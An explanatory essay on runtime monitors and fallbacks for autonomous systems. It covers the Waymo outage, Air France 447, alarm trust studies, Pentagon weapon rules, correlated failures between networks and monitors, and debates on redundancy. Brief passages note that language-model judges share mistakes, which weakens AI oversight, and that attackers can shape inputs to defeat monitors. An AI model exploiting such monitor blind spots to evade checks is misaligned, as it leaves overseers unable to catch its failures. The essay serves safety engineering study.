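Waiting for a person is a reasonable fallback for one car, but it worked badly for a large fleet on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

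Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company adopted this precaution early in its deployment and that it had worked in smaller power cuts. In a larger power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed.

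Waymo (2026) gave more figures in a filing to the same California regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended service at about 5.55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, almost two per car, though some had other causes, such as congestion. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96 percent of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

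Such a backlog can grow surprisingly fast. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars rarely wait long when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Companies can run large fleets with few remote workers only because cars usually need help at different times.

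The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

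Waymo's account and the city's differ on some points. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had records of at least four. Waymo also reported no notable problems at dark traffic lights in the first few hours, but firefighters arriving at the burning substation at 2.20 pm found one of its cars in the way. The city expects that many incidents are missing from its records because staff were too busy to write them down.

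Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because the cars detected their own uncertainty and responded cautiously, as their designers had intended. But many of their requests for help may have been unnecessary. Waymo notes that nobody can always tell whether a car needed the help it was waiting for.

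Some stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each car separately. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole district as having no power, so that cars there send requests less often. Both changes supply the diagnosis of a district-wide power outage, which no single car could make from its own cameras.

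At a later hearing described by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised and agreed with city officials that companies rely too much on emergency workers to move disabled vehicles.

### Handing control to a surprised crew

A pilot who suddenly has to fly the aircraft has a much larger task than a remote worker who confirms that a junction is clear. On 1 June 2009, the computers on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, handed control to the crew. The aircraft then crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

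On Air France 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigators. The disagreement disconnected the autopilot and switched the aircraft to a mode called alternate law, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). In that mode, the computers no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft, that is, flying it at so steep an angle to the airflow that the wings lose much of their lift.

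The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The computers correctly detected that the airspeed readings were unreliable, but the handover to the pilots failed. The cockpit displays didn't make it clear that the airspeeds disagreed, so the pilots knew that the autopilot was off but had to work out why for themselves. They did not apply the airline's procedure for unreliable airspeed.

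The pilots also had a stall alarm, which at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA suggests several reasons why they did not respond to it. One is that the alarm had sounded briefly at the start, and they may have thought those first warnings were false. The alarm later stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured airspeed was so low that the computers rejected the data the alarm depended on. When one of the pilots lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the alarm started again.

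Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* argues that the autopilot should not have switched itself off, and that the pilot should have known what to do when it did. Both points have some merit. The standard response to unreliable airspeed is to hold a set nose angle and engine power, which a pilot can do without knowing why the probes failed. In principle, a computer could do it too, at least for long enough to tell the crew what had happened.

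Drawing on a report by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, the same article argues that modern weapons crews get most of their information from screens, so a person who approves a computer's decision using only that computer's data is not an independent check on it. Handing the decision to a person helps only if they have other information, or at least enough time to look for some.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

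Psychologists distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means attending to other things while it is silent. One might expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed failures to reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They had 32 students perform a tracking task while watching a simulated system for failures, using an imperfect alarm. An alarm prone to misses appeared to reduce only reliance. An alarm prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it hurt overall performance more. This is a concern for engineers who tune a monitor to catch every failure and accept extra false alarms. The students had no training as operators, and a missed failure harmed nobody, so the result doesn't show that false alarms are worse than misses in a real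 vehicle.

Below some level of reliability, an alarm also seems to be worse than none. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies and put that level at about 70 percent. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, which is also when they most need help. The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues combined were right about roughly 58 percent of images. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the frequency of failures differ, but it suggests that a crew might do better with those alarms switched off.

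A continuous display of uncertainty may avoid some of these problems. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*, put 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow and showed one group a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself. On average, these drivers trusted the car less and took control faster when they needed to than drivers without the display, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They had time to prepare, which a sudden alarm doesn't allow.

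The display in that experiment showed drivers how far to trust the car, and drivers had to take over the whole task themselves. The display tracked the difficulty the car was actually having. A display based on a neural network's own confidence could make drivers slower to take over when the network was wrong but highly confident.

### A display that shows which sensor is in doubt

A more detailed display might also give the operator a diagnosis. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes one designed for the pilots of small city aircraft. The system compares positions from GPS, lidar and an inertial unit. In the main scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal.

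The pilot sees a map with a marker for each source, so any disagreement appears as a distance between markers. The display also describes that distance in everyday terms, such as within a building, a block away or across town. A warning icon marks the doubtful sensor. The pilot can accept or reject the warning. If the pilot does neither within five seconds, the system can switch to a more reliable sensor by itself.

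This gives the pilot the kind of information that the crew of Flight 447 had to work out for themselves. It identifies the doubtful source, the size of the disagreement, and the system's proposed response. But the diagnosis in this scenario depends on the assumption that lidar and the inertial unit are more reliable than GPS, and Ganeriwala and colleagues acknowledge that those two can also be wrong.

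The five-second limit matters because pilots may not answer. The team checked a formal model of the design with a pilot who never responded, and found a case where the system kept using an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. An automatic switch prevents this. Five seconds may be enough for a pilot in steady flight, but a car at 27 metres a second would travel 135 metres in that time.

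The "learning" in the title refers to the warnings. The system always warns about large errors and never about normal ones. For the two levels in between, it learns each pilot's preference, scoring each decision to warn or stay silent +1 if it matches that preference and −1 if it doesn't. A coloured bar for each sensor shows the pilot what the system has learned.

This should reduce needless warnings, but it could also remove useful ones. A pilot who rejects several correct warnings, perhaps because the error is not yet causing any trouble, trains the system to stop giving them. The bar shows this change, but the pilot has to remember to look at it.

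Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the display with a computer script in place of a human pilot, so the trials show only that the software can learn a fixed set of preferences. Even that result is hard to interpret, because the example scores contradict the listed preferences. The preferences include a warning for small lidar errors and none for small inertial errors, but the scores for giving those warnings are −1.00 for lidar and 0.95 for the inertial unit, the reverse of what the preferences should produce. Researchers still need to give real pilots this display, make some of its warnings wrong, and measure whether those pilots choose the right sensor sooner than pilots with a plain alarm.

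### What the Pentagon requires

The US military's rules for displays and for ending an engagement are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), which replaced the 2012 original. Its terms remain in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

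The directive requires displays and controls that trained operators can readily understand, such as ones that show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. They must also provide "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. None of these requirements mentions uncertainty or unfamiliar inputs, so either a monitor's alarm or a light showing that the launcher has power could count as feedback on system status.

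Another rule requires a weapon to complete an engagement within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Scharre (2023) points out that the area limit is new, since the 2012 version limited only the time.

The directive therefore provides for both holding fire and handing over to a person. A breach of the limits triggers these fallbacks, but the directive doesn't list doubt about the target as a trigger. A weapon that mistook a bus for a tank within the permitted area and time could fire without breaking this particular rule. Commanders could close the gap by making a monitor's approval one of the "operational constraints", which the wording seems to allow.

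The directive comes closest to requiring a runtime monitor in one of its ethical principles for AI, under which systems must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Its policy section requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, but sets no limit on missed failures or false alarms. Scharre considers "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than the earlier word, "ensure".

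Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before they enter service. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Crews of these weapons have the least time to respond to an alarm and can suffer the most harm from holding fire. The exemption removes only the senior review, so the rules on testing, displays and ending an engagement still apply.

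## When the monitor and the network fail together

Every fallback action begins with an alarm, so none of them helps when the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent. The chance of such an undetected failure is

P(undetected failure) = P(network fails) × P(monitor misses | network fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a perception network misjudges 1 percent of the obstacles it meets. Its engineers test the monitor on a large set of failures, mostly caused by blacked-out or very noisy images, and find that it misses 5 percent overall. If it also misses 5 percent of the failures that matter on the road, then 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, and one obstacle in 2,000 gets past both. But the failures that matter may be of another kind, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk. If the monitor misses 60 percent of those, then 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, or about one obstacle in 167.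 The danger is 12 times as great, although the monitor's test result hasn't changed.

A monitor's error rate over all inputs is even less informative. A monitor that gives the wrong verdict on 5 percent of all obstacles could be wrong about every one of the network's mistakes, because the network is wrong about only 1 percent of obstacles.

The useful figure is therefore the share of the network's failures that the monitor misses. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports this figure for a monitor that applies fixed rules to a network's output. In 100 difficult driving scenarios, the network failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one failure, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output while still in the area. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification, not to the monitor, but a pedestrian would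 be in the same danger either way. With only 31 failures, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers met this problem long before they used neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Engineers calculated the method's reliability by multiplying the programs' failure rates, on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

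In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

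Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

A program's overall failure rate can mislead about how well it would check another program. Version 20, from Irvine, failed in 936 of the million tests, or 0.09 percent. Version 8, from Virginia, failed in 323, and version 20 failed in all of those too. As a check on version 8, version 20 would have been wrong every time version 8 failed. Comparing their answers might still have exposed some of the failures, since two wrong programs don't always give the same wrong answer.

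Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they appeared at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, but a computer's rounding can make the results differ in borderline cases. At least two students overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small problem and did not show that the method never works. Some advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

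Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, and their results support the original finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the same specification to agents from several companies. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many contained the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

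Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 times on average and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all single-program failures. Without it, the average is about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program.

### Why hard inputs are hard for both

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the usual explanation that some inputs are harder than others for every system. Suppose a network and its monitor both handle 90 percent of images perfectly. On the remaining 10 percent, each fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each then fails on 1 percent of all images, and multiplying the two rates predicts a joint failure on 0.01 percent. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, ten times as high,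 because the network fails only on the hard images, where the monitor's failure rate is 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

In general,

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each system fails on a particular input. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two tend to find the same inputs hard. In this example it is 0.0009, nine times as large as the product of the failure rates. It can also be negative, which is what engineers would like from a monitor: one that works best on the inputs where the network is weakest.

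### What a monitor shares with its network

The most obvious way the monitor and the network can fail together is through a shared sensor. If both read the same camera, dirt on the lens or a fault in the image processor affects them both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables two parts that should protect each other. Littlewood and Rushby cite the October 2008 accident of an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus builds its flight controls from different programs that back each other up, but the software for removing false spikes from one sensor's readings had no such backup and used a poor method.

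Separate sensors can also fail from the same cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by origin and cites studies of heat-induced calibration drift in both lidar and radar, so a hot day could affect two sensors at once. Calibration faults are also hard to notice. A camera that has turned by one degree still takes sharp, ordinary pictures, but an object 50 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position.

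Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often separate sensors miss the same object. They ran one network on camera images and another on lidar data from the same drives, and checked each against 187,544 labelled objects. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

| Distance of object | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Lidar network misses, given that the camera network missed |
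|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 19% | 16% | 28% |
| 10–30 m | 43% | 31% | 46% |
| 30–50 m | 62% | 43% | 57% |
| Over 50 m | 77% | 62% | 76% |
| All | 54% | 40% | 58% |

For 31 percent of the objects, both the camera and lidar networks failed, compared with about 21 percent if their misses had been independent. Distance explains part of the gap, since both networks struggle with faraway objects, but their misses are still dependent within each distance band. At under 10 metres, lidar missed 28 percent of the objects that the camera missed, compared with the 16 percent expected if their misses were independent.

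Neither network was a monitor, and many of the missed objects were probably too far away or too well hidden to affect the car's driving. The lidar network still found 42 percent of what the camera network missed, so a second sensor is well worth having, although it catches fewer failures than its own miss rate suggests.

Shared training data can also make the monitor and the network fail together. If a type of pedestrian is missing from the images, or people have labelled it wrongly, every network trained on those images has the same gap. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of classifier on the same 2,000 small photographs and compared their mistakes. Networks of similar design made strongly correlated mistakes, but the mistakes of the convolutional networks, the type most used for images, correlated only weakly with those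 of the other designs. Giving the monitor a different design from the network may therefore remove much of the dependence even when both learn from the same data, although the study used small networks that the researchers had not tried to make accurate.

Some newer monitors use language models as judges. Discouragingly, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes.

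The monitor and the network are most closely linked when they share internal features. A monitor that reads the network's internal values can't detect anything those values don't reflect, which probably explains the runway monitor's poor results under heavy noise. Li and colleagues, who ran the test with dogs and cats, add that only a few of the internal values help to reveal an unfamiliar input. Engineers usually can't tell which ones without examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which they don't have.

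One remedy is to use information from outside the network. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a monitor that also uses a foundation model, a large general-purpose network, to catch people the detector missed when the detector's internal values look normal. The foundation model does not share the detector's features, but it still relies on the same camera.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) points out that existing guarantees assume a monitor's errors are either absent or random. That assumption fails when an attacker shapes the input, because the monitor's errors then depend on the network's in a way that no average can capture.

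### How retraining can weaken a monitor

Even a monitor with its own sensor and no learned parts depends on the network in one respect, because the network determines which failures the monitor has to catch. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied what happens when the mix of failures changes.

In their simulation, a neural network drove a car through a city, and the monitor, a conventional program, detected obstacles with lidar and braked in an emergency. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips. They ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. Then they replayed it with the monitor and allowed emergency braking only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them.

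The table compares the second and fifth stages at two of the four traffic levels, converted to crashes per 100 kilometres.

| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Stage 2 | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Normal | Stage 5 | 29 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Stage 2 | 69 | 52 | 17 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Stage 5 | 51 | 31 | 20 |

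In normal traffic, further training removed 21 crashes per 100 kilometres, but the monitor would have prevented about that many anyway. The crashes it couldn't prevent remained, so its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented, fell from 76 to 57 percent although its program had not changed. With twice as many vehicles, the better-trained network crashed 26 percent less often by itself but 18 percent more often with the monitor.

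Engineers who measured the monitor's coverage once and reused that figure for the stage 5 car would have predicted 10.7 crashes per 100 kilometres, averaged over all four traffic levels. The actual rate was 17.4, compared with 15.4 for stage 2.

These cars were far worse than any real one, and Terrosi and colleagues trained the network only once, so another training run might have gone differently. The small rise in normal traffic may be chance. They present the result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. The result still undermines any safety argument that assumes the effect can't happen. Engineers can retrain a network without rechecking its monitor only if the monitor stops every dangerous command, and this one never prevented more than 76 percent of the crashes. With such a monitor, engineers have to test the network and monitor together after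 every round of training.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show that engineers can avoid much of this difficulty with a monitor that is "possibly perfect". They call a monitor perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. The idea grew out of work on Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. There, a protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor.

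Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails when it is needed, and p_B the chance that the simple one contains any dangerous fault at all. If the simple system is perfect, the pair can't fail. The pair can therefore fail only when the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. This gives the bound

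P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid here, although it wasn't for the student programs. When one of two merely reliable programs fails, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. But the simple system either contains a fault or doesn't before any input arrives, and a hard input can't change that. For the same reason, retraining a network changes p_A but not p_B.

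The value of p_B is how likely engineers think it is that the monitor will miss any failures, though it is easy to mistake for a miss rate. If it is 1 percent, they are 99 percent sure that the monitor will catch every failure, and in the worst case there is a 1 percent chance that it will catch none. Every car with the same monitor shares that risk, so one fleet in a hundred would then have no protection, rather than every fleet missing 1 percent of failures.

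The bound leaves out causes that defeat both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the systems have to do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these:

P(both fail) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates. With their example values, C = 1 in 100,000, P_A = 1 in 1,000 and P_B = 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. A flawless simple system would only halve this result, because C would remain.

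For a monitor that watches a continuously running system, they give a similar formula:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

F_A is the system's own failure rate, and M is the rate of failures from anything the system and monitor share, such as a sensor. If a perception network fails once in 100 hours and P_B is 1 in 1,000, then F_A × P_B is one undetected failure in 100,000 hours. But if the monitor uses the same camera, and bad images cause both to fail once in 1,000 hours, M is 100 times as large as that product. Almost all the remaining danger then comes from the camera, so further proofs about the monitor's program would do little to reduce it.

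The argument works only if the monitor is very simple and engineers have strong evidence that it is free of faults, preferably a machine-checked mathematical proof. A single failure in the final testing invalidates the claim, and the engineers must then replace the monitor.

A monitor must also check the right property. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send commands to the pumps. An independent device could detect low fuel, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to prevent false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby argue that a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

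False alarms matter as well. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank for a time. A monitor had registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second, which its designers considered physically implausible, so it treated this as a failure of the data connection and reset it. But the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its program met the specification would not have prevented the blackout.

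The main obstacle to a possibly perfect monitor for perception is that nobody can write "the network has misjudged this image" as a simple rule. Engineers can prove that a short program raises an alarm whenever an image is darker than a set limit, but darkness is only a rough sign that the network is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between a property and the event it stands for varies from case to case, so it can only be reliable, never perfect. The learned detectors can't support a claim of perfection either, since they already miss failures in tests.

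Engineers come closer when they can replace the question about the image with a simpler one about the vehicle, as Collins did for the taxiing aircraft. A program that brakes a car whenever radar shows an object within stopping distance could be short enough to prove correct, but the proof would not cover a pedestrian the radar does not detect.

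## Whether a monitor reduces or adds to the complexity Perrow described

A runtime monitor adds another part to the system, with its own faults and new connections to the network, the controls or the operator. Perrow's theory predicts that such connections will give small failures more ways to combine. His critics answer that the effect depends on the kind of safety device, and that some kinds simplify a system.

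### When safety devices cause accidents

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow draws on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*. Reactor designers had protected plants mainly by adding spare components to take over from failed ones. Hagen concluded that failures which disable several components at once are "the result of adding complexity to system designs". The abstract of his 1980 review, *Common-mode/common cause failure*, contains the same phrase and attributes such failures to a "supersafe philosophy". Perrow notes the irony that engineers often add the complexity to prevent such failures.

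One of Perrow's cases is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) discuss in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Its designers had added a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 the piece broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The publisher of Perrow's book also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

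Perrow's wording is more careful than these cases might suggest. He writes that in a tightly coupled system "operator action or the safety systems may make it worse", because for a time nobody knows what the problem is. In his 1981 article on Three Mile Island, he grants that safety systems and backups help prevent accidents, although he thinks they cannot keep up with complexity.

Perrow also treats hidden information as a separate problem from added safety devices. He quotes an engineer at a chemical plant who described how operators lowered the fuel pressure during start-up while watching the temperature of the gas leaving a furnace. Over part of the pressure range, the extra fuel passed through unburned and had no effect on that temperature. The thermometer was accurate but did not show the excess fuel. A safety device can mislead people in the same way if it measures something that usually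 accompanies danger rather than the danger itself. Frosted blur caused this problem in the runway monitor that checked brightness, colour and edges.

Perrow observes that operators who already have an explanation for what is happening tend to fit a new alarm into it, while operators who have no explanation may suspect that the alarm is wrong. Both reactions are usually reasonable, because alarms far outnumber accidents.

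### Extra guards and extra engines

The political scientist Scott Sagan generalised the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for reasons the design researcher Don Norman summarises in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

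An added part can fail in a way that disables all the others. *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*, from Institutional Investor, retells Sagan's example of an aircraft with extra engines. Suppose the aircraft can fly on a single engine, and each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping during a flight and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.1 in 100,000. With four, the chance that every engine stops is almost zero, but the total risk rises to about 4 in 100,000 because more engines can explode. A monitor that can brake a car adds a similar risk because it can brake at the wrong moment, whereas one that only turns on a warning light can't cause that kind of damage.

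Sagan's other two mechanisms involve people. With shirking, each person checks less carefully because others are checking too. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. A monitor can't shirk, but an operator who trusts it may watch the road less, and engineers who expect it to catch the network's mistakes may test the network less.

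Overcompensation means using up the added safety by taking more risk. If a rain detector halved a robotaxi company's accidents per kilometre in heavy rain, and the company then drove three times as far in such rain, its accidents in those conditions would rise by half. Norman adds that hard-working people bypass safeguards that get in their way, for instance by propping open locked doors. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system feared that pilots would bypass it too after a single needless pull-up.

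Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepts that these mechanisms exist but points out that nobody knows how strong they are. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), he shows how much Sagan's result depends on one assumption. Sagan's model of shirking starts with a single guard who is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead tries reductions of 15 percent of the current value, or 5 percent, for each added guard.

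If one successful guard is enough, a force of N guards fails only when all of them fail. Its effectiveness is then

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

where e is the effectiveness of each guard. This formula fits the values Bunn quotes, and it gives the following results:

| Guards | Minus 15 points each time (Sagan) | Times 0.85 each time (Bunn) | Times 0.95 each time (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
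| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, adding a third guard does harm and six guards are useless, while under Bunn's milder rule extra guards keep helping. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, but has no data to settle the matter. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though its results, too, depend on its assumptions.

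Bunn also describes effects that work the other way. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were so badly outgunned, so adding colleagues might make each of them more effective. A traitor who would be a disaster among five guards would make little difference among twenty. Bunn proposes collecting evidence from mock attacks, in which teams with harmless weapons try to break in.

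Engineers can follow this advice more easily than nuclear plant managers can, because they can run the same network thousands of times with and without its monitor. The simulations of the emergency-braking monitor did roughly this, but the monitor could not cause crashes in them. Tests without people cannot show whether people will shirk or take more risks.

Bunn also points out that a guard force has no single level of effectiveness, because a force that can stop three attackers may be helpless against ten. American regulators therefore specify the attack that each kind of site must be able to defeat. The equivalent for a perception monitor would be a written list of the failures it must catch, with their severity, instead of one overall detection rate.

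### Which kind of device is a monitor?

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, and find his argument about redundancy compelling. But they disagree with his conclusion that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties. They think he reached it because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered.

They also list replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary complexity, and separating parts so that a fault in one doesn't spread. Engineers can also add interlocks, which prevent a step until some condition holds, as when a microwave oven won't start with its door open. Connectors that fit together in only one way prevent wiring mistakes without adding anything for an operator to understand. Some measures work even when nobody has foreseen the cause of an accident. For example, designers can provide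 lifeboats without predicting every way a ship could sink.

Air traffic control is their best example of separation. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and phases of flight, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. The example also weakens their charge against Perrow, because he uses it himself. In *Normal Accidents*, he writes that better organisation and "technological fixes" appear to have reduced both complexity and coupling in air traffic control. His *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* also recommends dividing systems into units with "monitored links" between them.

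How often a simpler design will do is still disputed. Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, less connected designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, though they admit that engineers choose complex designs because those do more and are more efficient. They give examples but don't count how often a simpler design was available. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) gives an example from weapons, the simple safeguards in nuclear warheads. These rely on isolating critical parts, using firing signals that stray electricity is very unlikely to imitate, and keeping the weapon inoperable until somebody needs it.

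Dulac and colleagues put "monitoring" and interlocks among the more effective methods, but they rank "protection systems", together with redundancy, among the least effective and most expensive. It isn't obvious which group a runtime monitor belongs to, because that depends largely on how engineers use it. If a delivery drone can't begin its descent until a separate sensor confirms that the ground is clear, the monitor is an interlock. If the drone descends relying on its camera network and a monitor stops it at the last moment, the monitor is a protection system, even if it uses the same sensor.

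A monitor's effect also depends on what else engineers change when they add it. On the Boeing aircraft, the monitors came with a command to slow down, which gave every part of the system more time. Adding the same monitors to an otherwise unchanged aircraft would add parts without giving the system more time. Perrow similarly wants engineers to design in redundancy and other safety measures from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents. Many monitors for perception networks are later additions, since their main attraction is that they can guard an already trained network.

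### An Air Force hazard analysis

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, examined a design of this kind on paper. They planned a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. Three safeguards surrounded the network:

- a collision filter, which changes the network's commands as little as possible to keep the two aircraft apart and inside the permitted airspace
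- an envelope monitor, which hands control to a pilot if the speed, the load or another measurement passes a limit
- a safety pilot, who can take over at any time

The team used a method called STPA, which covers causes of harm other than broken parts. Analysts take each signal in the system and ask how it could cause harm. A part might send a command in the wrong situation, fail to send it, send it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or too short a time. For each unsafe action, the analysts record how it could happen and what the designers should require.

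| Part | Unsafe actions | Scenarios that could lead to them |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 4 |
| Collision filter | 5 | 16 |
| Envelope monitor | 6 | 6 |
| Safety pilot | 5 | 5 |

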